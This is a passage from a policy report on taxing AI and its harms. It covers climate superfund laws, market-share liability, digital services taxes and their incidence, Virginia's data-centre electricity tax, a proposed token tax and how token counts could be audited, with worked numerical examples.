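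If the total is fixed, the companies that are billed must also cover the shares of those left out. If ten equal companies shared $75 billion, each would owe $7.5 billion. If four were beyond the state's reach and the total stayed the same, the other six would owe $12.5 billion each. Since the bills are for past emissions, a company couldn't reduce its bill by polluting less now. These laws would help pay for flood defences but do little to correct anyone's behaviour.

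On 31 August 2026 federal judge Brenda Sannes struck down New York's law. She ruled that the federal Clean Air Act left no room for a state scheme based on worldwide emissions, and that billing foreign producers would intrude on foreign policy, according to Gravel2Gavel's *Federal Court Strikes Down New York’s Climate Superfund Act*. On 23 September another federal judge permanently barred the state from enforcing the law. Regulators had only just begun to work out what each company owed, according to Drugmand's *Court Deals A Blow To New York's Climate Superfund Law* (2026), so the rulings did not test their calculations.

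States have the measurements they need to divide climate costs among companies, but they may lack the legal power to charge them. A federal court heard two challenges to Vermont's law in March 2026 but had not ruled by September. The US Supreme Court may settle the question for every state in *Suncor v. Boulder County*, a Colorado lawsuit against oil companies that it heard on 5 October. Winters (2026) wrote in *States want to make Big Oil pay for climate harm* that a decision might not come until spring 2027.

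### When market share penalises the safer firm

A firm's market share is a fair guide to its share of a harm when each unit sold does about the same harm, whoever sells it. This may be roughly true of some AI harms, such as any job losses from office assistants that do the same work equally well. Market share is a much worse guide to fraud, because criminals look for the model that refuses least.

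Suppose AI-assisted fraud costs $10 million a year. A careful developer sells 80% of all tokens and a careless one sells 20%, but each of the careless developer's tokens does ten times as much harm on average.

| | Careful firm | Careless firm |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | $2.9 million | $7.1 million |
| Bill by market share | $8.0 million | $2.0 million |
| Harm avoided if it halves its harm per token | $1.4 million | $3.6 million |
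| Resulting saving on its own bill | $1.1 million | $0.7 million |

The careful firm pays almost three times the harm it does. The incentives are just as bad, because when a firm prevents harm, its bill falls by only its market share of that harm. A safeguard costing the careless firm $1 million would prevent $3.6 million of fraud but cut that firm's bill by only $0.7 million, so the firm wouldn't install it.

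One remedy is to assume by default that a firm's share of the harm matches its market share, and let the firm prove otherwise, as California did for DES makers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* suggests following the American Superfund law on toxic waste, which it describes as making each polluter liable for its share unless it proves that it owes less. An AI developer could use its logs to show that it blocks most fraudulent requests, which would give it a reason to keep the logs. But a developer whose logs would count against it could delete them and accept the default. To make that choice expensive, the default would have to be well above the average, like the EU's marked-up emission values for imported steel.

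## What did digital services taxes show about taxing revenue?

A firm's revenue in a country is much easier to measure than the harm it does there. More than a dozen countries have taxed the local revenue of large internet companies through digital services taxes. Britain collected about £2.4 billion this way in four years without serious trouble. These countries' experience is useful evidence on how to collect a tax from foreign technology firms, but it offers very little guidance on how high a corrective tax should be, because none of them based its rate on an estimate of damage.

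### One firm's bill

The British and French taxes are broadly similar. The details below come from the UK government's *Digital Services Tax Review Report* (2025), Tax Notes, and Langenmayr and Muddasani's *Navigating the Amazon* (2025).

| | United Kingdom | France |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 2% of revenue | 3% of revenue |
| Services | Search engines, social media, online marketplaces | Online advertising, sale of data for advertising, marketplaces |
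| Minimum worldwide revenue from these services | £500 million | €750 million |
| Minimum domestic revenue from them | £25 million | €25 million |

Neither country's digital services tax covers what a company earns by selling its own goods. If Amazon sells a kettle from its own stock, it owes none of this tax on the sale. If another shop sells the kettle through Amazon, the tax applies to the fee Amazon charges the shop, not to the price of the kettle.

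Suppose a group earns £4 billion worldwide from a marketplace, £525 million of it from British users. The first £25 million is exempt, so the group pays 2% of £500 million, or £10 million. It can usually deduct this from its taxable profits, which saves up to £2.5 million at a corporation tax rate of 25%. A group with a low profit margin can choose a rate of 0.8 times its margin instead of 2%. With a margin of 1%, this group would pay 0.8%, or £4 million.

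The group decides which revenue is British using whatever information it already has about where its users are, and it may make reasonable adjustments. France instead multiplies worldwide revenue by an estimate of the country's share of the activity. If a platform earns €10 billion from adverts and shows 4% of them to people in France, it pays the 3% tax on €400 million, or €12 million. This is simple to calculate, but if adverts shown in France sell for twice the average price, the true French revenue is €800 million and only half of it is taxed.

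The buyer and seller in a marketplace sale can also be in different countries. According to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, the French rule counts a sale as French if either of them is in France. Two countries with this rule would both tax the marketplace's fee on a sale between them. Britain reduces the overlap by halving its charge when the other party is in a country with a similar tax.

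### Yield and administration

The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* reports that the British tax raised £358 million for its first year, 30% more than forecast. Annual receipts grew from £380 million in 2021–22 to £808 million in 2024–25. The official forecast for 2030–31 is £1.4 billion, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Digital Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031* (2025). Setting up the tax cost HMRC, the revenue authority, £6.3 million, or about 0.25% of the first four years' receipts. This excludes companies' spending on new accounting systems, which the government's review does not estimate.

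The tax was cheap to collect partly because so few groups paid it. Only 18 did in the first year, and five of them supplied about 90% of the money. Officials had misjudged who would pay. Of the 20 groups that first expected to pay, 11 concluded that they owed nothing. IFC Review reports that a parliamentary committee saw the unexpectedly high receipts as a sign that HMRC had not properly understood the tax.

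By 2025 HMRC had found no avoidance or fraud, only honest mistakes and disagreements about the rules. This is encouraging, though HMRC may have missed some avoidance. In 2022 the National Audit Office was unsure whether HMRC had identified every group that should pay, and worried about enforcing the tax against groups with no British premises. HMRC drew up plans for dealing with companies that refused to cooperate, but has not had to use them.

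The review gives no error rate for users' locations, but a moderate error would matter little. If 3% of British users appeared to be abroad because they disguised their internet connections, the group in the example would underpay by roughly £300,000 on a bill of £10 million. That error is far smaller than the uncertainty about any of AI's harms except its electricity use.

Companies found it harder to identify users when a transaction passed through several firms, and HMRC had to issue guidance on the problem. AI developers would often face it too, because many sell other businesses access to their models. A developer may see a request from a German retailer's server in Ireland and not know that a shopper in Leeds typed it.

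### A dispute about where profits belong

Countries generally tax a foreign company's profits only if it has a physical presence there. An internet company can earn a lot from people in a country where it has hardly any staff, and can move its patents and software to a low-tax country. In 2018 the European Commission estimated that digital businesses paid an effective tax rate of 9.5% on their profits, compared with 23.2% for traditional firms. Governments taxed revenue because companies could not shift it abroad so easily. Britain promised to drop its tax once there was a global agreement on how to divide taxable profits among countries. Bloomberg Law's *UK Studies Global Deal on Digital Taxes by 2027 Amid OECD Delays* (2025) reports that the target date for that agreement slipped from 2024 to 2027.

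*The Digital Services Tax as a Tax on Location-Specific Rent* (Cui and Hashimzade, 2019) offered a more theoretical defence. It compared the tax to an oil royalty, likening the profit a platform earns from a country's users to the profit a company earns from that country's oil wells. Neither argument depends on showing that a platform harms people, so a government that accepted both would tax harmless and harmful platforms at the same rate.

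Campaigners have since cited harm as another reason for the tax. In September 2026, Tax Justice UK published a letter from British civil society groups in *Don't cave in to Trump on digital services tax* (2026). The letter blamed platforms' algorithms for a mental health crisis among young people and asked the government to extend the tax to AI companies. Even if the groups are right about the algorithms, the 2% rate came from a debate about profits, so it would match the damage only by coincidence.

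### Who bore the tax?

If a digital services tax took only the profit that a platform earned from its location, the platform would bear the tax and prices would stay the same. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* notes that whether this happens depends on the cost of serving one more customer.

Suppose a monopoly platform could sell 100 adverts if they were free, and loses one sale for every £1 it adds to the price. If showing an extra advert costs nothing, the platform earns most by charging £50. A 2% revenue tax doesn't change that, because the price that maximises revenue also maximises the 98% the platform keeps. If the platform instead delivered parcels at a cost of £40 each, with the same demand, the tax would raise its most profitable price from £70 to £70.41. Customers would bear 41p of the £1.41 tax on each parcel, or 29%. If several firms competed and charged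 just enough to cover their costs, the tax would raise the price from £40 to £40.82, and customers would bear all of it.

The companies' announcements suggest that their customers pay the taxes. Amazon raised its fees by 3% for French sellers in 2019 and by 2% for British sellers in September 2020 (*Digital Services Taxes and Their Incidence*). Google charges advertisers a surcharge close to each country's tax rate, and Apple passed the taxes into app prices (Michel, *Foreign Digital Services Taxes Are Bad, but the Alternatives Are Worse*). Meta did not add a charge until July 2026, when it introduced "location fees" for advertisers in several European countries (Michel, *The Washington Anti-DST Consensus*).

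A surcharge on the invoice may not leave the customer worse off by that amount. Google sells most of its adverts by auction, so an advertiser who will pay at most £1 for a click can respond to a 2% surcharge by bidding 98 pence. The total then hardly changes, and Google bears the tax. To find out who bears the tax, researchers have to compare prices with what they would have been without it.

Langenmayr and Muddasani did this for Amazon in two steps. First they collected the fees Amazon published between December 2017 and February 2022 for storing and delivering other sellers' goods. They compared fees in France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom, which introduced taxes in that period, with fees in Germany, which did not. They also compared the four taxing countries with one another before each tax began.

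| | Tax rate | Estimated rise in Amazon's fees |
|---|---|---|
| France | 3% | 2.5% |
| Spain | 3% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 3% | 1.6%, not distinguishable from zero |
| United Kingdom | 2% | 6.8% |

The French and Spanish figures are close to full pass-through. The British figure is too large to reflect the tax alone, since Amazon's price list gave the charge for the tax as 2%. The pandemic and Brexit raised delivery costs in the same months, perhaps more in Britain than in Germany. With five countries, one unusual case also moves the average a good deal. The 2025 version of the study found that Amazon passed on about half of the tax on average, while Langenmayr and Muddasani's 2026 version found that it passed on roughly all of it in most countries.

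In the second step, the researchers measured the effect on shoppers. For each product, they compared the price from sellers who used Amazon's delivery service with Amazon's price for the same item from its own stock, since the taxes don't apply to Amazon's own sales. After the taxes began, the sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% relative to Amazon's. In France, Spain and the United Kingdom, the extra amount shoppers paid was 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax Amazon owed. Rounding may explain some of the excess, since a seller who owes 10 pence more may raise the price by 20.

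Book prices make the result more convincing. French and Spanish law fixes the prices of new books, so sellers there could not pass on the fees. Book prices did not respond to the tax in either country, though prices of other goods did. In Britain, where booksellers set their own prices, book prices rose about as much as those of other goods. It seems safe to conclude that shoppers bore much of the tax, but the exact multiples are less certain.

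Sellers may also bear a substantial part. Tsai (2021), in *Incidence of Platform Fees*, studied two other increases in Amazon's fees, which affected only some products, and found that consumers bore about 45%. Before the French tax took effect, a forecast cited by the Tax Foundation put the shares at 55% for consumers, 40% for online vendors and 5% for the digital companies. The split between customers and small businesses differs across these sources, but the platform does not pay most of the tax or fee in any of them.

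The tax therefore mostly failed to make large foreign companies pay more. But a corrective tax is supposed to raise prices, so the same evidence would count in the tax's favour if the taxed service did harm in proportion to its price. There is no sign that the British tax noticeably reduced use. The share of people using social media rose from 88% in 2019 to 96% in 2024, although it might have grown slightly faster without the tax.

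### The American response

The companies that pay the most in digital services taxes are American, and the United States has treated the taxes as attacks on them. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative (USTR) investigate foreign practices and impose tariffs in response. In December 2019 the USTR found the French tax "unreasonable or discriminatory", according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025), and it later announced 25% tariffs on some French goods. USTR (2021) reached similar findings against Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the United Kingdom. The tariffs never took effect. In October 2021 five European governments, including those of Britain and France, agreed to credit companies' digital services tax payments against their future tax bills under a global deal, and the United States dropped the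 threat.

Canada gave way under heavier pressure. In June 2024 it passed a 3% tax on revenue going back to January 2022, and that October Google began adding a 2.5% surcharge to adverts shown in Canada. On 27 June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, the Canadian government announced that it would repeal the tax, for reasons unrelated to whether it could measure the revenue.

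In June 2026 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on all goods from any country that imposes a digital services tax on American firms, and said it would override existing trade deals (Xinhua, *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax*, 2026). He may lack the power to act that quickly, because the Supreme Court struck down his country-by-country tariffs in February and tariffs under Section 301 require an investigation first. *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says* (Hubacker, 2026) reported in April that the Trade Representative had already drafted possible actions. The threat still had some effect, as Britain signalled in August that it might reconsider its tax (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026), though the tax was still in force when the civil society groups wrote their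 letter a month later.

Britain sells roughly £60 billion of goods a year to the United States, over 70 times what its digital services tax raises. A country that taxes mostly foreign AI companies would face the same imbalance. Suppose an AI tax would do £200 million of net good a year and American tariffs would cost the country £5 billion. A 4% chance of those tariffs would cancel the gain.

A corrective tax might be easier to defend than a digital services tax, because a government could point to the harm and charge domestic firms at the same rate. To make that case credibly, the government would probably have to avoid revenue thresholds that only a few American companies exceed. A tax on power station emissions would easily meet this condition. But a good argument may offer little protection against a president who objects to American companies paying at all.

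A government also gains by setting a tax higher than the harm justifies if foreign shareholders would bear it. The economist James Hines showed in 2023 that countries have a reason to set digital services taxes inefficiently high. If the finance ministry that would collect a tax also estimates the damage, its estimate would need independent checking.

### Taxing adverts to change the business

Some economists have proposed taxing digital advertising revenue for a corrective purpose. In a 2019 *New York Times* article, Paul Romer proposed a tax on targeted digital advertising, with higher rates for larger companies. He wanted to push platforms towards charging subscriptions, so they would have less reason to collect personal data and keep people scrolling. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson went much further in 2024, proposing a 50% tax on a company's digital advertising revenue above $500 million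 a year. They argued that advertising rewards platforms for provoking strong emotions, which spreads misinformation and damages users' mental health.

The rate makes a great difference to whether this would work. Suppose a platform can earn money from each user in one of three ways, all costing the same to run:

| | Before tax | After 2% tax on adverts | After 10% | After 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
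| Adverts in a feed designed to be addictive | $100 | $98 | $90 | $50 |
| Adverts in a calmer feed | $90 | $88 | $81 | $45 |
| Subscription without adverts | $60 | $60 | $60 | $60 |

The platform switches to subscriptions only if the tax exceeds 40%. Below that, it keeps the addictive feed and pays the tax. It never chooses the calmer feed with adverts, because the tax takes the same fraction of advertising revenue from both feeds. Romer's argument, and Acemoglu and Johnson's, therefore depends on subscriptions being less harmful than adverts. That is plausible for the collection of personal data but less certain for addiction, since a subscriber who can't stop scrolling is also unlikely to cancel. A chatbot company that already relies on subscriptions for its revenue would owe nothing, even if its product harmed people.

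Neither proposal derives its rate from a measured external cost. A 50% rate reflects a judgement about how much pressure platforms need. This is similar to Baumol and Oates's use of targets, except that officials have no measurable standard for deciding when to stop raising the rate.

### Maryland's law

Maryland passed the first American tax on digital advertising in February 2021, over the governor's veto. The president of the state senate said Romer's article had inspired him, but the law sends the money to schools. The rate rises from 2.5% for companies with at least $100 million of worldwide revenue to 10% for those with more than $15 billion. If two companies each earn $100 million from identical adverts shown in Maryland, a corrective tax would charge them the same amount, but under Maryland's law one may owe $2.5 million and the other $10 million because its worldwide revenue is higher.

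The companies challenged the law in state and federal courts. In October 2022 a state judge ruled that the tax violated the Constitution and the Internet Tax Freedom Act, a federal law that stops states from taxing online commerce more heavily than its offline equivalent. Maryland's supreme court threw out that ruling in May 2023 because the companies should first have sought refunds through the state's tax system. It did not decide whether the tax was lawful, and the companies took their claims to the Maryland Tax Court. Companies could also use the federal act to challenge a state tax that applied to an AI service but not to the human service it replaces.

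A separate clause barred companies from passing on the tax through "a separate fee, surcharge, or line-item". They could still raise their prices by the same amount, as long as they did not list the tax on the invoice. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the clause violated the companies' freedom of speech. The clause would have hidden the tax from the customers paying it without making platforms bear any of it. A legislature might well want to hide a tax after seeing how Canadians reacted to a visible carbon charge.

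### Does a revenue tax reward a safer product?

A platform that removes fraudulent adverts loses the revenue they brought in. Suppose it would have to spend $1 million on screening and give up $2 million of revenue, for a total cost of $3 million. A 50% revenue tax would reduce that cost to $2 million, because half of the lost revenue would have gone to the government. If screening also saved the platform $2.5 million in lawsuits, it would be profitable with the tax but not without it. A 2% tax would reduce the cost only to $2.96 million, which is still more than the savings.

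The effect can just as easily go the other way. Suppose moderators cost a platform $3 million a year and bring in $4 million of extra advertising, because brands don't want to appear next to abuse. Without a tax, the platform will employ them. Under a 50% revenue tax, it would keep only $2 million of the extra advertising, less than the moderators cost, so it would let them go. A revenue tax discourages spending that increases sales, including spending on quality and safety. A profit tax would avoid this, since the company could deduct the moderators' pay, but it would give the company no reason to hire more.

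To reward safety directly, a government would have to vary the tax rate with some measure of harm. If the rate were 25% for an addictive feed and 10% for a calmer one, the platform in the table would keep $75 from the first and $81 from the second, so it would choose the calmer feed. Revenue would still be a convenient base for the tax, but the incentive would come entirely from the gap between the two rates. Officials could set that gap only by deciding which feeds are addictive and how much harm they do.

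## Which measurable quantity could carry an AI tax?

A corrective AI tax needs a quantity that is recorded, that an auditor can check, and that rises and falls with a harm. Few candidates meet all three conditions. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, and five general tax reforms, and recommends no single approach. Only a few, such as a tax on data centres' emissions, fall directly on something that harms third parties.

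| Base | Who holds the record | How to check it | How firms could avoid it | Harms it follows | Choices it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Utilities, and operators that generate their own | Meters | Moving to another state or country | Carbon, air pollution, strain on the grid | Using less power, but not cleaner power |
| On-site emissions | Owners of turbines and generators, if the law requires monitoring | Exhaust monitors, fuel invoices | Switching to untaxed grid power | Carbon and air pollution, directly | Filters, cleaner fuel |
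| Computing power | Cloud companies, data-centre owners | Cloud bills, chip logs | Using their own or foreign data centres | Electricity use, loosely | Models that need less computing |
| Tokens | Developers, and companies that host models | Invoices, access to the model | Using their own hardware, changing token sizes | The amount of AI use, but no harm closely | Shorter answers |
| AI revenue | Developers | Financial audits | Bundling AI with other products | No harm closely | None directly |
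| Layoffs | Employers, state unemployment agencies | Payrolls, benefit claims | Not replacing people who leave | Job loss from any cause | Keeping and retraining staff |

Faivre and Cen don't choose among the bases either. They argue that the closer a tax's base is to the harmful activity, the stronger the case for the tax as a correction. A base closer to profits suits a tax meant to share AI's gains.

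The government may not have even the best records. Every utility meters its large customers, but in March 2026 two senators still had to ask the federal Energy Information Administration to make data centres report their energy use each year, according to *Warren, Hawley Lead Bipartisan Push For Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements* (Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren, 2026).

A tax on computing power would cover the training of models as well as their use, while a tax on tokens sold to customers would miss training. But Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on rented computing would encourage large firms to build their own data centres. A government could tax in-house computing too, but it would have to tax each unit of computing, because a firm using its own data centre pays no price that could be taxed.

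### Electricity taxes in Virginia and Congress

Virginia began taxing data centres directly on their electricity use in July 2026, in what appears to be the first American tax of its kind. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets the rate at 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour until the end of June 2028. The tax also covers power generated on site, so operators can't avoid it by installing their own turbines. Utilities list the tax on the bill, and operators report the power they generate themselves.

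The rate came out of a budget dispute. Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* reports that the governor, Abigail Spanberger, opposed ending a sales-tax exemption for data centres, and that legislators ended the deadlock by keeping the exemption and adding the electricity tax. The formula for a wrong rate implies that a tax of $11 per megawatt-hour achieves about 21% of the possible gain if the damage per megawatt-hour is $98, Muller's national average, and 48% if it is $39.

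However, the exemption is worth much more than the tax. The Uptime Institute (2026) reports that operators received about $1.94 billion in sales-tax benefits in fiscal year 2025, more than three times the $600 million a year that Virginia can keep from the new tax. A company deciding whether to build there still receives a subsidy overall, but once the site is running, the tax gives the company a reason to save electricity.

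That reason to cut back weakens as the industry grows, because Virginia refunds anything it collects above $600 million. Revenue reaches that limit at about 55 terawatt-hours a year. If data centres used 80 terawatt-hours, they would pay $880 million and get $280 million back, shared in proportion to what each had paid. The average tax would then be $7.50 per megawatt-hour, and at 120 terawatt-hours it would be $5. A large operator has even less reason to cut back, because using less also shrinks its refund. An operator using a quarter of the 80 terawatt-hours would save only about $5.60 for each megawatt-hour it avoided. Nothing about the damage from a megawatt-hour would justify charging less for it when data centres use more electricity.

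The tax rate is also the same whatever the source of the power, as Bacon's Rebellion points out in the title *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*. Representative Andrea Salinas's bill in Congress has the same weakness. It would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could pay for public lands, affordable housing, hazardous-waste clean-up and infrastructure.

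Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres' energy use in May 2026. The Miami Herald quotes her calling for a "reasonable excise tax" through which "families could recoup some of the gains of AI". She wants bigger data centres to pay more, and a flat charge per kilowatt-hour would do that. If the rate itself rose with a data centre's size, the tax would no longer match the damage, because a kilowatt-hour drawn from the same grid at the same time causes the same pollution whoever uses it.

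In a 2026 white paper for the Senate Finance Committee, Senator Ron Wyden's staff proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators. They mentioned higher energy prices, drained resources and "workforce upheaval", and concluded that the country needs "new streams of revenue". The tax could supply that revenue, but an operator that switched to cleaner power would owe just as much as before.

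Politicians chose these rates without calculating them from the damage. Writers and academics have proposed taxes that do start from an estimate or formula for the damage, including Slow Boring's carbon tax on data centres and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's tax on automation. The *Clean Cloud Act* falls in between. It has the right base, carbon emissions, but its starting rate is far below most estimates of the harm.

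### Representative Casar's token tax

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representative Greg Casar introduced in August 2026, would tax large AI companies to pay for public jobs in fields such as housing and child care. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the tax would also save jobs by offsetting the tax advantage firms get from automating them. So the bill is meant to change firms' incentives as well as fund public jobs.

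*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill under which a company would owe the greater of 2% of the value of its tokens and 3% of its revenue from AI services and certain dealings with affiliates. Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and would increase if unemployment rose above that. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models.

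The bill is known as a token tax, but it would usually tax revenue. A company would owe either 3% of its AI revenue or 2% of the value of its tokens, whichever is larger, so the token calculation matters only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. According to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the calculation uses the fair market value of all tokens processed, so this could happen when a company gives many away. Officials would then have to estimate a price for tokens that nobody bought.

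The starting rates are small compared with the estimated harm. If AI does a $60,000 job for $18,000, a 3% tax adds $540 to the cost of automating it. The model of lost customers produced charges of $9,000 and $21,000 for such a job in a very competitive market. A $540 charge would achieve 12% of the possible gain in the first case and 5% in the second. Reaching even the $9,000 charge would take a 50% tax. Whatever the rate, an employer that spends $18,000 on AI to help a worker it keeps would owe as much as one that spends $18,000 on AI to replace her.

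Linking the rate to unemployment makes some sense. Davis and von Wachter's figures imply that losing a job costs a worker about twice as much when unemployment is high, so the right charge is probably higher then too. But the rate would also rise in a recession unrelated to AI, and no employer could lower it noticeably by keeping its own staff.

### Counting the tokens

Casar has argued that a token tax is practical because AI companies already count tokens to bill their customers. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that anyone can say what one token is. Both have a point, because each developer can count its own tokens, but the counts aren't comparable across developers.

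Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give the most detailed account of how a government might check the numbers. They would have the cloud company that runs a developer's model audit the count and report the tax due. It would try three methods in order:

1. Outside checks: the cloud company compares the developer's reported tokens with independent logs, without looking inside the model.
2. Norm-based assessment: officials charge for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses.
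3. Inside access: the law makes the developer show auditors how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues describe the first two as unsolved problems. A government starting now would have to rely on inside access, which they intend as a last resort because developers want to protect their trade secrets.

Token counts are hard for outsiders to check because only the developer sees the whole process. A model may write 5,000 tokens of hidden reasoning before it gives a 200-token answer, and an auditor who sees only the answer has to guess the number of hidden tokens. Software can also divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, so a developer could report the smallest count. A developer could also charge customers for an expensive model while secretly running a cheap one. Irwin and colleagues suggest research on watermarks and on secure chips that would record the count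 as the model runs. They would apply the same rules when the cloud company and the developer are one firm, but the government would then lose its independent check.

Norm-based assessment, an idea borrowed from Norway's taxation of oil, would tax each request on the model's average token use instead of the actual number. Officials would need to know which model a company had used and keep that model's average up to date, with separate averages for different languages. Taxing the average also weakens the incentive to use fewer tokens. If the norm is 1,000 tokens a request and nobody can verify the real number, a developer that uses 3,000 pays tax on 1,000. As with the EU's default values for imported steel, officials would have to set the norm well above the average to give heavy users a reason to accept an audit.

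The tax that Irwin and colleagues describe would not need most of this auditing, because it is a percentage of what the developer charges for tokens. At 10%, a developer that bills $1 million owes $100,000 however many tokens it sold, and an ordinary auditor can check the invoices. A government needs to count tokens only if it charges a fixed amount per token or wants to tax tokens that nobody pays for. The percentage tax is a sales tax on AI and has the same weaknesses as the taxes on digital revenue.

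A fixed charge per token would also tax the same use differently. If one model divides an answer into 1,000 tokens and another divides it into 1,300, the tax on the second would be 30% higher for the same words. Irwin and colleagues worry less about this, since it would encourage developers to divide text more efficiently. They take differences between languages more seriously and favour separate rates. If a sentence needs 20 tokens in English and 60 in another language, speakers of that language would otherwise pay three times the tax for it.

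### Private hardware and foreign suppliers

A company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers buys no tokens, and no cloud company sees its use. Irwin and colleagues propose registering advanced chips internationally and building monitoring into the hardware, but they present both as subjects for research. Casar's bill would charge the company that deploys an open model if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. Tax officials would therefore have to work out why a firm's wage bill fell, the same problem that makes AI layoffs hard to count.

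Foreign supply is easier to deal with, at least for sales to the public. A token tax applies where the customer is, so a developer can't lower it by running its model in a low-tax country. Faivre and Cen note that many governments outside the United States already tax digital services this way and have the seller collect the tax at checkout. A supplier with no local staff or assets might still refuse, and a small country has little power to make it pay. Irwin and colleagues suggest that countries act in groups, partly because the United States has threatened tariffs over digital services taxes.

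### Which uses should pay?

In *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood ask how governments could raise money if AI eroded revenue from wage taxes. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.) They would rely at first on consumption taxes and would separate AI services that people consume from AI that firms use in production. In TaxProf Blog's example, a tax would apply to someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter but not to someone who uses it to build an advertising campaign.

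Exempting business use makes sense for raising revenue, because a tax on business inputs discourages production. But as a correction for job losses, the tax would then fall on the wrong people. A firm that replaced its accountants with AI would owe nothing, because it would be buying tokens for production, while the person who wrote the love letter would pay. Irwin and colleagues adopt the exemption even though they present the token tax as a way to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers. The tax can't do that while exempting business use, so a government that wants to slow automation would have to tax business use too.

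Irwin and colleagues also compare tokens with floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic that AI chips perform. If a developer halves the arithmetic needed to write 1,000 tokens of computer code, a tax on arithmetic falls by half, but the code replaces as much human work as before, so they conclude that tokens follow the economic effect better. Arithmetic follows pollution better, because halving it roughly halves the electricity used, while a token tax would stay the same. Tokens are also an inconsistent measure of work, since a better model may do the same job with half as many.

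### What a perfect count would still miss

If 1 use in 100 does all the harm, a flat token tax captures only 1% of the possible gain, however exactly auditors count the tokens. If each harmful use did $50 of damage, the tax would be 50 cents a use, which might deter a student without deterring a fraudster.

By the same formula, a flat electricity tax captured about 94% of the gain from separate state rates, and half the gain from hourly rates in the example of gas and surplus wind. These are shares of different totals, so they don't show which tax would do more good in dollars. They are still some evidence that a government would gain more from raising a low electricity rate, such as Virginia's, than from perfecting a token count.

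### The case against taxing AI in particular

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, Albrecht calls a tax on computing "about as bad as a tax can be" by the usual standards of public finance. Like Korinek and Lockwood, he objects to taxing something firms need to produce. He allows that such a tax might be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI. His objection is therefore strong against a tax meant only to raise money, but it doesn't rule out a corrective tax if the harm is real and the rate matches it.

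Taxes could also drive AI companies abroad. Senator Mike Rounds, quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026), said that if you tax AI "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere", perhaps to China. The risk depends on what is taxed and at what rate. A company can avoid an electricity tax by moving its data centres abroad, but it would still owe a tax on sales to Americans. Virginia's $600 million tax is less than 2% of the $33.2 billion of equipment that data centres bought tax-free there in one year, so the tax alone seems unlikely to drive many away.

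A related worry is that a tax would reduce investment. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, estimate that a bill ending one tax break for data centres would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05%. That is a small effect, especially for an estimate by opponents of the bill, though a tax at several times the rate could do much more damage. To protect innovation, Irwin and colleagues would wait to tax AI until its profits reached "transformative levels". Profit is the wrong test for a corrective tax, since pollution from an unprofitable company does as much harm.

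The hardest objection to answer is that AI revenue is difficult to define. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to a $30 subscription and raises the price to $36. Its AI revenue could be $6, some larger part of the $36, or nothing if the company calls the assistant a free extra. Faivre and Cen suggest that a firm should pay the tax on any product it advertises as AI. This rule is cheap to administer and would discourage false claims about AI, but a firm could avoid the tax by no longer calling its product AI. An electricity tax doesn't require a definition of AI revenue if it covers every data centre, as Virginia's does.

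Several critics would change general rules instead of adding an AI tax. In *When Taxing AI, Don’t Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu favours broader taxes on consumption and reforms to unemployment insurance. Gordon and Patel, of the Brookings Institution and the Tax Policy Center, complain that lawmakers began arguing about which tax to adopt before deciding what it was for. According to Leddy, they expect a tax on AI to slow its adoption without raising enough money to fix the national debt, and they would tax income from capital more broadly. Such reforms might deal better with lost revenue and inequality, but they wouldn't give data-centre operators any reason to pollute less.

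### Charging safer developers less

Faivre and Cen suggest reducing the tax for firms whose systems do well on tests of safety, fairness or privacy. In principle this could overcome the main weakness of a token tax, but most of the improvement would have to come from safer products rather than from customers using less.

The earlier example shows why. A careful developer has 80% of the market, and a careless one's tokens do ten times as much harm on average. If 1 use in 100 still does all the harm, charging each developer a rate equal to its own average harm raises the captured share only from 1% to 2.7%, because both rates still fall mostly on harmless uses. But the formula treats the harm from each use as fixed, so it leaves out any reduction in harm when a developer adds a safeguard to lower its rate.

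The discount for a safeguard should equal the harm it prevents. If r is again the share of prevented harm that reappears through another supplier:

discount per use = average harm × share of harm prevented × (1 − r)

Suppose the average harm is 50 cents per use, and a safeguard blocks 80% of fraudulent requests in a laboratory test. Swindlers soon learn to rephrase their requests, so in practice the safeguard prevents only 40% of the harm, or 20 cents per use. Half of that harm then occurs through another model instead, so the right tax discount for the safeguard is 10 cents per use. A discount based on the test result would be 40 cents, four times as much.

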